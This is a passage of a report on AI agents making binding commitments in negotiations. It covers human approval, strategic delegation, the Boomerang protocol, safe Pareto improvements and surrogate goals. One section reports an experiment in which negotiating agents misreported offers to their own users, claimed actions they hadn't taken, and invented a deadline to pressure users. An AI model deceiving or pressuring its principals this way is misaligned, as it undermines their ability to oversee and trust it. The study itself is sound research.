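This protection assumes that the human's decision is really their own. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which discusses AI advice to organisations, uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that chooses which options to present and how to describe the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign everything. For example, the head of logistics saw only the two contracts that the agent had drafted.

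An experiment close to this procedure suggests that the problem is practical. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games. In some runs, the agent had only a written description of its user's preferences. In others, it could consult a user privately, and the user had to consent before a deal became final. Another language model played the user, who could see the agent's private messages but not the negotiation.

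A side's payout rose by 13.7 per cent on average when its agent had a user, but misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. In 14.3 per cent of games, the agent also misreported something to its own user, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or pressured the user for no reason. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. A language model identified this misconduct from the transcripts, so the exact rates depend on its judgement.

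When the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain in payout disappeared but the misconduct remained. A user who contributed only at the start recovered about half of the gain. A human who approves everything therefore adds little and may still be misled. Silence should never count as consent, and the person who signs should see the counterpart's own words next to the agent's summary.

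Pan and colleagues also looked for agents that present a user's mild preference to the other side as a fixed limit. An agent that did this while waiting for approval would be making an unauthorised threat in the user's name. If the other side made the threat public, the user could find it harder to back down.

Human involvement doesn't always improve the deal. Pan and colleagues found no significant gain in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently and had to find trades that helped both sides to do well. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which studied negotiations with several parties, suggests that delegating completely to an agent may work better than keeping people partly involved, because people sacrifice joint gains to make the outcome more equal. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the principal cares about equality.

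### Humans race too

The procedure does not stop the human from signing a reckless commitment. Schelling's examples of bargainers who pushed for early, immovable positions were all people. He describes national representatives who make public statements before a negotiation to turn public opinion against any concession, and warns that their position may then be more than the other side can accept. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also says that both humans and AIs might hastily make crude commitments.

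A human can also bind themselves by the way they send the agent. Schelling points out that an agent's instructions work as a commitment if they are hard to change and the other side can see them. For example, a messenger might carry an offer so far that new orders could not arrive before the deadline. Sending an agent with its own incentives can also create a commitment. An insurance company settling a car accident can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has a reputation to protect for the next accident.

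Economists call this strategic delegation. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed two firms whose owners decide how to pay their managers before the managers compete. Each manager is paid to maximise

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue,

and the owner chooses α. With α equal to 1, the manager pursues profit alone. With a lower α, the manager treats production as cheaper than it really is and so produces more. The other manager, who knows about this contract, does best to produce less. The owner thus gains by hiring someone who doesn't want exactly what the owner wants.

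An invented example shows what happens when both owners do this. The price is 100 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. Fershtman and Judd's formula gives an α of 0.7 when both owners choose their best contract. Each cell of the table lists the profit of A's owner first.

| | B pays for profit only | B uses α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays for profit only** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
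| **A uses α = 0.7** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

A and B each earn more by distorting their own manager's incentives, whatever the other does, so both do it and each ends up with 288 instead of 400. This is a prisoner's dilemma between two human owners. Neither manager has committed to anything, so a rule that applied only to managers would not have changed the outcome.

The result depends on what the firms compete over. If they sell different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd show that each owner wants a manager who keeps prices high, since the other manager will then raise prices too. Both owners earn more, at their customers' expense. In the table's example, by contrast, customers benefit because the price falls from 60 to 52. Leaving commitments to humans therefore doesn't ensure that the commitments serve anyone but the people who make them.

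Delegation gives an owner this leverage only if the other side knows the agent's incentives and expects them to last. Fershtman and Judd justify these assumptions by noting that firms rarely change managers' contracts and that managers learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings. An AI agent's instructions could be easier to inspect than a manager's contract, but a principal can usually rewrite them in a moment. The instructions bind the principal only if something prevents the principal from changing them, such as secure hardware or a deadline.

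Fershtman and Judd also consider an owner who orders the manager to produce 20 units, the amount each firm makes when both pay for profit only. The rival can't influence such a manager, so its best response is also 20 units, and both firms earn 400. But an owner who is unsure about demand or costs won't want to give such an order, because the manager couldn't react to what happens. The same uncertainty is a reason to give an AI agent goals rather than exact orders, and whoever sets those goals can then choose them strategically.

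Delegating to an agent may also usefully restrain the person it acts for. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed than they did directly. The review attributes the benefits of such delegation to people being unable to change course in anger at what others do. It adds that other studies found more selfishness and even cheating when people delegated. Asking a human to approve each binding term lets anger in the moment affect the decision again. A company could reduce this risk by giving signing authority to someone who took no part in the negotiation.

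### When asking a human fails

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* introduces a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on conflict between AIs. It lists scenarios in which AIs that sincerely try to do what their overseers want could still end up in a conflict that the overseers wouldn't endorse, even though one might expect such AIs to avoid disasters by checking with their overseers before any irreversible step.

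Developers may lock in an architecture that can't solve problems of information and commitment. For example, an AI might be unable to prove to a rival what it will do, or to reveal private information without giving away too much. When a dispute begins, the AI can ask its overseers, but the design has left them no good option to approve. Nobody treated that design choice as a bargaining commitment when it was made.

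AIs may also unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences. A principal who has relied on an agent's advice for years may have come to share its view of which rivals are hostile and which demands are fair, and then sign a commitment sincerely. For this reason, the researchers define an endorsed conflict by whether at least one principal would endorse the decisions that led to it after an appropriate process of reflection, rather than by whether a human approved it when it began. They admit that this definition is vague.

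In the remaining scenario, a catastrophe leaves the overseers dead or cut off, so they can't step in while the AI acts on a misunderstanding of what they wanted. An agent that follows the procedure wouldn't sign anything new without an answer from them, but it would still carry out its existing commitments.

#### The AI that has nobody left to ask

Refusing to act without approval can also do harm. In a 2026 example from CLR, an AI can't adopt a surrogate goal because a war has killed everyone who could approve the change. CLR proposes an exception only for adopting a surrogate goal when it is impossible to check in with humans.

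Both conditions could become loopholes. An AI under pressure might treat the lack of a reply as proof that nobody can reply, particularly if a rival is about to commit. It would also have to decide whether a change counts as a surrogate goal. CLR describes an agent with a surrogate goal as caring slightly more about the new goal than the original one, so adopting one changes the agent's values. A badly designed surrogate goal could do lasting damage with nobody left to correct it.

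How much this matters depends on how often the AI would invoke the exception wrongly. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a dispute arises when no human is left to ask, and wrongly adopting a goal causes as much harm as rightly adopting one prevents, the exception does more good than harm only if the AI wrongly invokes it in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the other cases. If rightly adopting a goal prevents 100 times as much harm as wrongly adopting one causes, the AI could be wrong in about 1 in 10 of those cases. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether the added risk is minimal, as CLR believes, depends on the AI's reliability as well as on the wording.

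It would be safer for humans to approve a specific surrogate goal in advance, along with a test for their own absence that the AI can't influence. The AI would then have no discretion over what changes. Advance approval also fits CLR's point that a surrogate goal may have to come before any other bargaining commitments, so an exception that applies only after a war has killed everyone may come too late.

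### Decisions that nobody can check

Everything so far assumes that a well-informed person could tell a good commitment from a bad one. DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that this may not be true for some irreversible decisions, because what counts as a catastrophic mistake depends on philosophical views that nobody can objectively verify. These include views about which beliefs are rational, what makes a decision good, and how to allow for possibilities one hasn't thought of.

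DiGiovanni illustrates this with two copies of an AI, as capable as possible at everything one can test, deciding how to approach acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties who never communicate. One copy puts the probability that certain distant superintelligences make decisions as it does at 0.213. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number. The answer, that they have worked well before, assumes a standard for what "working" means. The copies consider asking more copies of themselves, but that would only repeat the problem. They then turn to their developers' recorded opinions, but they would have to idealise these and can't say what that involves.

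The story is a deliberate caricature, but it shows why handing such questions to later, wiser AIs isn't enough. The first AIs to receive them start with some attitude, which shapes what their successors believe. Success on tasks with checkable answers gives little assurance that people would endorse that attitude.

Deferring to humans has similar weaknesses. Luck may determine which humans the AI asks, and competition may favour people whose views are convenient over people who have thought carefully. DiGiovanni still sees some value in getting philosophically careful people involved early.

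The difficulty also affects ordinary bargaining. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice fears a costly conflict with Bob and commits to accepting any offer above 20 per cent. If she had known about the Fair Policy, she would have preferred it and been in a stronger position. A human asked to approve her commitment might not have known about it either, so the approval would show who was responsible for the commitment, but not that it was wise.

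This supports a small addition to the drafting step, a list of the assumptions about fairness and rationality that a commitment would fix in place. If the person who signs can't tell whether those assumptions are sound, and waiting would do little harm, it is usually better to decline than to guess. DiGiovanni notes that many of these decisions needn't be urgent in themselves.

### Hours against seconds

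Waiting for a human reviewer is less attractive when an offer may lapse. The reviewer can turn down bad deals but takes time. The table below uses the earlier deal, which pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, so signing immediately is worth 5 on average. The offer is equally likely to lapse at any moment and lasts six hours on average, so the chance that it is still open after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/6).

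| Time to approve | Offer still open | Value if the human catches every bad deal | Value if the human catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 hours | 72% | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 6 hours | 37% | 3.3 | 2.6 |

A perfect reviewer is worth waiting for if approval takes less than about three and a half hours. For a reviewer who catches half of the bad deals, the limit is about two hours. Riskier deals justify longer delays. If the chance of a bad deal were 0.2, an agent signing alone would gain nothing on average, so even a six-hour review would be an improvement.

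The other side can also use the delay to commit first. In the game of chicken, a human who hears an hour later that the rival has committed can only Swerve and take −20, whereas a fast agent might have committed first. But if both sides had sent agents that commit within seconds, they would probably have crashed. Against a rival that will commit anyway, a fast agent might lose 100 instead of 20.

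Slowness can be an advantage if the rival knows about it. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the staff because a robber gains nothing by threatening people who can't open it. An ultimatum that expires in ten seconds is equally pointless against a company that needs at least an hour to accept anything. The delay doesn't help if the rival has already committed or would be happy to take its business elsewhere.

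When many agents act at once, human approval may be too slow to contain a conflict. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AIs faithfully pursuing their principals' conflicting intentions would act far too quickly for any existing human process to settle the disputes. It still says humans must drive the final process, because no AI would have the backing of everyone affected. Having humans approve individual contracts doesn't provide such a process, because each signer represents only one side.

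Companies could save time by approving a range of terms in advance. The head of logistics might authorise the agent to sign any storage contract that costs up to 43,000 a year and that the company can leave on 60 days' notice. The agent could then answer within seconds and ask only about terms outside the range. But if the warehouse learns of the limit, it has a reason to ask for 43,000. And if the company sets a lower limit, shows it to the warehouse and ensures nobody can raise it before the deadline, it has made the same kind of commitment as Schelling's buyer.

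## Waiting periods and renegotiation as alternatives to a ban

Agents could keep the ability to bind themselves but include a way to withdraw from their commitments, or agree in advance what happens if those commitments conflict. The designs below exist only as forum posts and mathematical models.

### Commitments that lapse on a clash

The simplest safeguard is a clause that cancels a commitment if it conflicts with someone else's. In the game of chicken, a driver would commit to "Dare, unless the other driver has also committed to Dare". If both drivers use this clause and neither sees the other's commitment in time, both commitments lapse and both drivers can still Swerve.

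The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) warned that a rival can exploit such a clause by demanding more. The payoffs in the game of chicken show how serious this is. Suppose each driver chooses between a commitment that lapses and a firm one, and a driver whose commitment lapses then Swerves. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B's commitment lapses on a clash | B's commitment is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A's commitment lapses on a clash** | −20, −20 | −20, 10 |
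| **A's commitment is firm** | 10, −20 | −100, −100 |

These are the payoffs of the original game, with the lapsing commitment in place of Swerving and the firm one in place of Daring. The clause prevents a crash when both drivers use it, and a driver who uses it loses nothing against one who hasn't committed. But each driver still gains by leaving it out when the other includes it.

A better clause would depend on who committed first: "Dare, unless the other driver committed to Dare before I did". Two drivers with this clause can't crash, and only the later one gives way. But they must agree on who was first, and each must know in advance which commitments would clash with its own. Clashes are easy to identify in chicken, where there are two actions. In a dispute over trade or territory, it may take some time to notice that two commitments are incompatible.

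### The Boomerang protocol

A protocol called Boomerang would give agents a shared record of who committed first and time to look for clashes. Agents would make their commitments on a common system, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body, which records when each one was published. It has three basic rules:

1. Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period, and nobody can shorten it.
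2. During that period, the agent may withdraw. Before the period ends, it submits its final decision as a hash, and it reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. A final decision may depend on another agent's final decision only if the other agent's commitment becomes final earlier.

If agents could end the tentative period early, they would race to do so. Under the second rule, an agent cannot intimidate its rival by announcing that it will never withdraw, because if it proved this to the rival before the deadline, the rival could use that knowledge to cancel the commitment. The third rule lets only the later agent give way if the earlier one stands firm.

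Suppose Alice and Bob play chicken with the usual payoffs, the tentative period is one minute, and they have three minutes before they would collide.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice commits to Dare. This becomes final at 1:01. |
| 0:02 | Bob, who hasn't yet seen Alice's commitment, also commits to Dare. This becomes final at 1:02. |
| 0:53 | Bob submits a hashed decision: "If Alice doesn't withdraw, I withdraw." |
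| 0:55 | Alice submits a hashed decision: "I don't withdraw." |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision. |
| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers. Her commitment stands, Bob's is cancelled, and he Swerves. |

With ordinary commitments, both drivers would have lost their steering wheels by 0:02. Here, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20. The name comes from the idea that a steering wheel thrown out of the window flies back once, and the driver can catch it.

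Bob could have submitted a decision to Dare regardless, hoping that Alice would lose her nerve. But because Alice can't see his decision before making hers, he has nothing to gain from this:

| Bob's decision | Bob's payoff if Alice stands firm | Bob's payoff if Alice withdraws and Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Dare regardless | −100 | 10 |
| Withdraw only if Alice stands firm | −20 | 10 |
| Withdraw regardless | −20 | −20 |

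The conditional decision is at least as good as the others in both columns. Alice can work this out, so she stands firm.

In the earlier example, where the delay is a tenth of the period, keeping commitments tentative for longer than that delay would prevent every crash and raise the average payoff from about −23 to −5. The drivers would still hurry, because being first is worth 30 more than being second. The protocol is meant to confine the race to the very beginning, so that agents can do their later thinking without time pressure.

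#### Adding room for a bargain

A commitment that someone publishes in the first second is unlikely to be a good one, even if it doesn't cause a crash. Suppose Bob then thinks of a better plan, in which both drivers stop and he publicly declares Alice the braver driver and pays her 1. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20. But Alice would have to give up her commitment to Dare, and she would want a guarantee that Bob will do his part. The third rule prevents this deal because her decision becomes final before his and so can't depend on it.

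A fourth rule fixes the problem by letting the later agent offer the earlier one the option of making its own decision depend on the later agent's commitment. The earlier agent may refuse. Alice might want to refuse because her inability to react to Bob makes her position strong.

At 0:37, Bob tentatively commits to the new plan, on condition that Alice withdraws her commitment to Dare. His plan becomes final at 1:37, and he lets Alice's decision depend on whether he keeps to it. At 0:55, she submits the decision "If Bob keeps to his new plan, I withdraw." By the time Bob has to confirm the plan, her decision is fixed. If he backs out, she Dares and he gets −20, so he confirms the plan and both stop.

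The published timeline has a small gap here. Bob's earlier decision withdraws his commitment to Dare only if Alice keeps hers. Once she gives hers up, he is bound both to Dare and to stop. He would need to submit a decision that withdraws his commitment whether or not Alice keeps hers.

The fourth rule also brings back some of the original bargaining problem. If Bob pays Alice an amount *t*, he gets −*t* and she gets 10 + *t*, so both prefer stopping if the payment is between 0 and 20. Alice can refuse the offer of 1 and wait for 15. Bob can make his offer so late that there is no time for another. The proposal suggests a deadline for offers and a minimum time before a refusal, so that everyone knows which offer is the last. This makes them less likely to miss the deal by accident, but Alice may still hold out for too much.

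#### Committing outside the system

One objection to Boomerang is that whoever moves first will prefer an irrevocable commitment, because it beats a revocable one. The reply is that Alice, who moves first, loses nothing by using the protocol, because nobody can force her to withdraw, her decision becomes final before Bob's, and he can't credibly threaten her in the meantime.

This reply holds only if both of them stay inside the system. Bob has lost the race by 0:02. But if he throws out a real steering wheel at 0:10, where Alice can see it, she has until 1:01 to withdraw her commitment, and she would do so because she prefers −20 to −100. The waiting period gives the loser almost a minute to overturn the result. If Alice foresees this, she'll throw out a real wheel at the start, and they are back in the original race.

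Boomerang therefore depends on making commitments outside the system harder, slower or less believable than those inside it. Participants might use the system because everyone else does. They could also punish agents that commit outside it, which is easier when an agent uses a smart contract than when it stakes its reputation. But punishment burdens whoever does it, so each participant would prefer to leave it to the others. It may be easiest to persuade a few important participants to adopt the protocol early, before anyone knows who will have the advantage in later disputes.

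An agent can also cheat within the system by using a proxy. It announces that it will never withdraw, then pays a reputable third party to add the random characters, compute the hash and submit it in the agent's name. As long as the proxy keeps those characters secret, nobody can prove that they know the decision, so nobody can cancel the commitment. Yet everyone believes the announcement because they trust the proxy.

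Reputation can also reward ruthlessness. An agent that always Dares, even when it committed second, may crash a few times, after which others give way to it. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but it would also destroy the reputations of agents that keep their word. The system could erase only the identities of ruthless agents, but then a new identity would be a sign of ruthlessness.

A waiting period is only a partial alternative to a restriction. It lets AI agents make irrevocable commitments after a delay, but it works only if something stops them from making such commitments without the delay.

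### Changing a plan after thinking of something new

A one-minute wait helps with mistakes that an agent can discover in a minute, but an updateless agent may follow a plan for years before it meets a situation the plan didn't anticipate. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what such an agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to the plan, while an open-minded agent works out how likely it should have thought the new possibility at the outset and switches to the plan that would have looked best then.

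Their example is a version of chicken with different payoffs. Alice faces a predictor who moves first but foresees exactly how she will respond. She gets 0 if the predictor Swerves and she Dares, −1 if the predictor Dares and she Swerves, and −10 if both Dare. A normal predictor Swerves if she plans to Dare whatever happens, but Dares if she plans to Swerve in response.

A "crazy" predictor Dares no matter what Alice plans. If the probability of meeting one is *c*, always Daring is worth −10*c* to her and giving way is worth −1, so giving way is better if *c* is above 1/10.

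Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She expects every predictor to Swerve, so she plans to Dare whatever happens. Then she sees one Dare. If she is closed-minded, she Dares as well and gets −10. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors before the game. If her answer is 1/2, always Daring would have been worth −5, so she Swerves and gets −1.

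If her answer is 1/20, always Daring would have been worth −0.5, so she keeps Daring even though this will probably cause a crash. She is still updateless, because she judges the plan by how it would have looked beforehand and ignores that the predictor has already Dared. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose such a probability.

A rival can exploit an agent's willingness to change its plan. If a normal predictor knows that Alice will Swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can Dare just to make her think of them. She then gets −1, whereas she would have got 0 against the same predictor if she were unwilling to change her plan. She could refuse to change her plan only when changing it would make her exploitable, but then she would keep Daring even when she thinks that crazy predictors are common.

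Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always choose the best plan by the agent's improved understanding and also protect the agent from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the rule that chooses the best plan, which seems right if the main concern is avoiding catastrophe. In this example, Alice loses 10 in a crash but only 1 from exploitation.

Macé and colleagues suggest that an open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded if deliberation takes a lot of resources, if it expects to acquire beliefs that it now rejects, or if others respond differently to a fixed plan. A fixed plan may be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. This is the same pressure that drives agents to commit too early.

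Open-mindedness also leaves much more to the agent than the revocable commitments in the three-part restriction do, because the agent, rather than a principal, decides whether a new possibility is important enough to justify a change of plan. Most ways for outsiders to verify that an agent is open-minded would also let its rivals learn how to exploit it.

### Changing the cost of a clash

Boomerang and open-minded updatelessness give agents a chance to withdraw. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) let each side keep its demand but change what happens if the demands clash. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the idea to unpublished work Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016. Oesterheld and Conitzer later developed it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for people who send representatives to play a game for them.

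An SPI has to leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define it for agents that submit programs which can read each other. Let *p* be the list of programs that the players would have used, *f*(*p*) the list after the change, and *U*<sub>i</sub> the payoff to player *i*. The change *f* is an SPI if

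*U*<sub>i</sub>(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) for every player *i* and every *p*,

and at least one player does strictly better for at least one *p*.

An SPI differs from an ordinary deal because it must hold for every *p*. Two drivers could agree to toss a coin to decide who Swerves, which would give each of them −5 on average. But if each is confident that the other would give way, each expects 10 without the agreement and refuses. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that a driver may also claim to be confident just to get better terms. With an SPI, the drivers don't need to agree about what would otherwise have happened.

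Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this can work in a version of chicken with new payoffs. The second driver has a third option, Concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver nothing. The second driver would never choose it, because Swerve is always better. Instead of playing directly, the drivers agree that each will write "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and that what they write will determine what they do and who pays whom.

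| First driver, second driver | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the papers read "Dare, Swerve", the second driver Concedes, which gives payoffs of 8 and 0, and the first driver pays the second 3. The other two outcomes in which someone Swerves work the same way, with payments of 5 and 4. If both papers read "Dare", the drivers draw lots. They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both Swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

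The agreement changes every payoff to half the original plus 2.5, so each driver has the same reasons to be bold or cautious as before. In both versions, Daring is better if the other driver Dares with a probability below 1/6. If the drivers write down what they would have done anyway, neither can lose from the agreement, and they don't have to settle who would have won.

That last step is an assumption. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally that players play two games in corresponding ways if the games have the same structure and neither contains an option that is always worse than another. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to comparing games in general, for example when a rule designer can't predict which outcome the players will settle on.

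The agreement also has to be binding, because a second driver who has written "Swerve" would rather Swerve than Concede, and a first driver who has received 8 would rather not pay 3 back. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments produced SPIs in many more randomly generated games than earlier methods did, with larger gains. They also show that if players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what the players write, an SPI exists in almost any game where their interests aren't directly opposed. Each extension requires the players to be able to make more kinds of commitment.

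### Renegotiation when demands clash

In an example from CLR, two AIs negotiate over which values to give a successor. If they can't agree, each will try to take over. They submit programs to a central server at the same time. Under A's program, A demands 50 per cent of the successor's values, whatever happens. Under B's, B demands 80 per cent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130 per cent, so B triggers the device.

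With renegotiation, each AI wraps its original program in another one. A's would look roughly like this:

```
if B's program does not renegotiate:
    demand 50%
otherwise:
    demand 50%
    if B refuses:
        propose "attempt takeover, without any doomsday devices"
        if B proposes the same:   do that
        otherwise:                act as the original program would
```

B's program is similar, except that it demands 80 per cent and triggers the device if A refuses and the proposals don't match. The demands still clash, but both AIs now make the same proposal, so they fight for control without triggering the device. This outcome is bad, but far better for both than if the device had been triggered.

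If a commitment lapses when it clashes with another, the side that made it gives up its demand, so a rival gains by standing firm. With renegotiation, B gets no concession from A by threatening to use the device, and A doesn't have to accept B's view of what is fair. CLR also describes a version in which the two sides simulate a war and honour the result. Single combat is an older example, in which two champions fight and their armies accept the outcome.

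#### Surrogate goals

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) calls a surrogate goal a "honeypot" because it draws threats away from what the agent originally cared about. Suppose a company's agent wants to protect a customer database, and designs its successor to dislike having a particular meaningless 40-digit number published slightly more than losing the database. A rival that would have threatened to delete the database can now threaten to publish the number, which is easier. If the successor refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the database survives.

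The successor has to be about as likely to give in to this threat as to an equally credible threat against the database. If it gives in less often, the rival will go back to threatening the database, and if it gives in more often, it becomes a more attractive target. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) names private information as a main obstacle, because neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the two threats are to the other. CLR suggests that the agent could make threats against the surrogate goal slightly more rewarding, to compensate the rival for the risk of switching. This makes the switch more likely, but the agent has to make extra concessions.

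### Why an agent might refuse

An SPI makes everyone better off if everyone adopts the same one, but each agent still has to be willing to adopt it. An agent might worry that its rival will demand more once a clash is less harmful, just as people with insurance may take more risks.

In Chicken, this could cancel the whole benefit. Suppose the drivers agree that if both Dare, they will both Swerve at the last moment, so each loses 20 instead of 100. If each still Dares with probability 3/11, as calculated earlier, both Dare about 7 per cent of the time, and the average payoff rises from −20 to about −14. But Daring is now never worse than Swerving, and is better if the other driver Swerves. If both respond by always Daring, each gets −20, the same as their average without the agreement. A driver who has got used to Daring will also crash into anyone who hasn't joined the agreement.

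An agent therefore has reason to join only if joining doesn't change its rival's demands. CLR calls one version of this condition participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had refused to take part. In the doomsday example, B would have to demand 80 per cent whether or not A's program renegotiates.

A stricter version, foreknowledge independence, requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse to renegotiate. Suppose B demands 60 per cent from everyone, but only because it expects most rivals to renegotiate. If it had known that A would refuse, it would have demanded 50 per cent. B meets the first condition but not the stricter one. CLR hasn't settled whether the stricter version is necessary. The question matters most for AIs whose developers have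 been counting on SPIs for years and may therefore have trained them to bargain harder.

#### Rivals who don't take part

A rival might also refuse to renegotiate and punish an agent for being willing to. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player who is certain there will be no such punishment never does worse in expectation by using some renegotiation program. More precisely, the player must be certain that if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other player's program will respond to the renegotiation program exactly as it would have responded to the original program inside it.

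One argument for this assumption is that if A offers a fallback only to rivals that don't bargain harder against agents like A, a rival that bargains harder loses the fallback. But CLR notes that rivals may not respond to such details. They might fear being exploited if they study A's program too closely, and instead demand more from any agent that uses SPIs. CLR also thinks one of the algorithms in the proof needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally, so rivals lose little by being aggressive. The fix looks straightforward, but CLR hasn't confirmed it formally.

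#### Checking what the other would have done

To check participation independence when B demands 80 per cent, A needs to know what B would have demanded if A had refused to renegotiate. CLR calls this a verifiable counterfactual. In the model used by DiGiovanni and colleagues, A can find out by reading B's program. Two companies' agents could rarely do this, because neither company would want to reveal its agent's bargaining strategy and neither could read the other agent's intentions from its weights.

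Surrogate goals may require less checking. If B could verify that A had given its successor a surrogate goal and handed it all later decisions, B might not need to know how the successor would have behaved in other circumstances. CLR lists this as a research question.

#### Choosing among improvements

The two AIs in the doomsday example happened to propose the same fallback. A might instead have proposed a simulated war while B proposed a real war in which B moves first. Either would be better than the doomsday device, but B would still trigger the device because the proposals don't match. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it looks much like the bargaining problem that SPIs were supposed to avoid.

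DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, which they illustrate with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's principal and 1 to the second's. Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first principal and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

Each assistant announces a set of outcomes it would accept, instead of a single fallback, and a fixed rule picks one in both sets. The first assistant can include slot 3 along with slot 1, its favourite. Adding slot 3 does it no harm, because slot 3 gives the second principal no more than slot 1 would. The second assistant can reason the same way about slot 2, so both sets contain slot 3 and the meeting takes place.

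In general, each player can expect at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the usual version of chicken, that payoff is −20, so two drivers who would have crashed both Swerve instead. An agent's set sometimes has to depend on the other agent's, because otherwise adding slot 3 could make the agent miss a better outcome that the other would have accepted.

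The guarantee limits the damage but doesn't produce a good deal. Compared with either of the slots the principals were arguing about, slot 3 is worse for one of them and no better for the other. The proof also assumes that nobody punishes an agent for adding such outcomes to its set. But where the alternative is catastrophic, even the worst efficient outcome may be a large improvement.

#### The justification gap

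Oesterheld has raised a different problem, which CLR calls the justification gap. People usually justify an SPI by comparing it with a particular default, such as telling a representative to play the game as well as possible. An agent may accept that the SPI is better than that default but still prefer a third strategy.

Fershtman and Judd's example of two owners shows how this might happen. Suppose both owners would pay their managers for profit only and earn 400 each, and someone offers them an SPI that would raise this to 410. Each owner might agree that 410 is better than 400, but notice that it could earn 448 by distorting its own manager's incentives if the other owner didn't do the same. The SPI is safe compared with both owners paying for profit only, but they could also choose other incentives.

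One way to close the gap is to find a change that improves on every strategy an agent might use, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do. Another is for the agent to adopt a surrogate goal before it considers what other commitments to make. It then makes those later choices with the goal already in place, so it no longer has to weigh the goal against them.

### How a ban could block these designs

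Almost all of these designs involve binding commitments. If B could abandon its renegotiation program after a clash, A would have no reason to trust that the doomsday device was ruled out. Under Boomerang, an agent can't withdraw a commitment once the tentative period ends. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal changes its own values or those of its successor.

The three-part restriction would therefore forbid an agent from adopting most of them itself. A list of forbidden devices could be a bigger obstacle, because Boomerang requires agents to publish hashes, and the earlier sample list included publishing a cryptographic commitment. A cost limit would allow a renegotiation program only if the agent could easily abandon it, and then a rival wouldn't rely on it.

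Humans could still adopt these designs on their agents' behalf, but they would have to do so at the right time. CLR argues that surrogate goals may have to come before any other bargaining commitments. If a developer bans all such changes, lets its agent build up a record of firm demands, and then approves a surrogate goal when a crisis begins, rivals might reasonably conclude that the agent chose its demands without having anything at stake. CLR also suggests that SPIs may be harder to arrange once one side has committed, so an agent that always waits could lose the chance to arrange one.

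A narrow exemption for SPIs would be more sensible than letting agents make any commitment they call an SPI. The strongest results assume programs that can read each other perfectly, and a mistaken surrogate goal could do lasting harm. Under the exemption, an agent could, with human approval, bind itself to a fallback that applies only after a clash, leaves every party at least as well off as the clash would have, and doesn't change the agent's demands. This wording is the report's own, and no developer has adopted it.

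An auditor could check the first two conditions by reading the fallback. The third is participation independence again, and checking it would require knowing what the agent would have demanded without the exemption. A developer could make this easier by having a person record the agent's demands before anyone considers a fallback, and by requiring the agent to explain any later increase.

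## Enforcing the limit through access, testing and law

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to tell it not to make irrevocable commitments. But Chan and colleagues note that language models can still fail to follow instructions reliably, so a principal has reason to back up the instruction by withholding the access an agent needs to bind itself, testing the agent, and arranging to undo its mistakes. Some laws also limit how irrevocable a commitment can be.

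A company can start much of this work alone. Chan and colleagues point out that human oversight of agents and ways of undoing their actions are useful even if few others adopt them, but a system for identifying agents works only if other parties recognise it.

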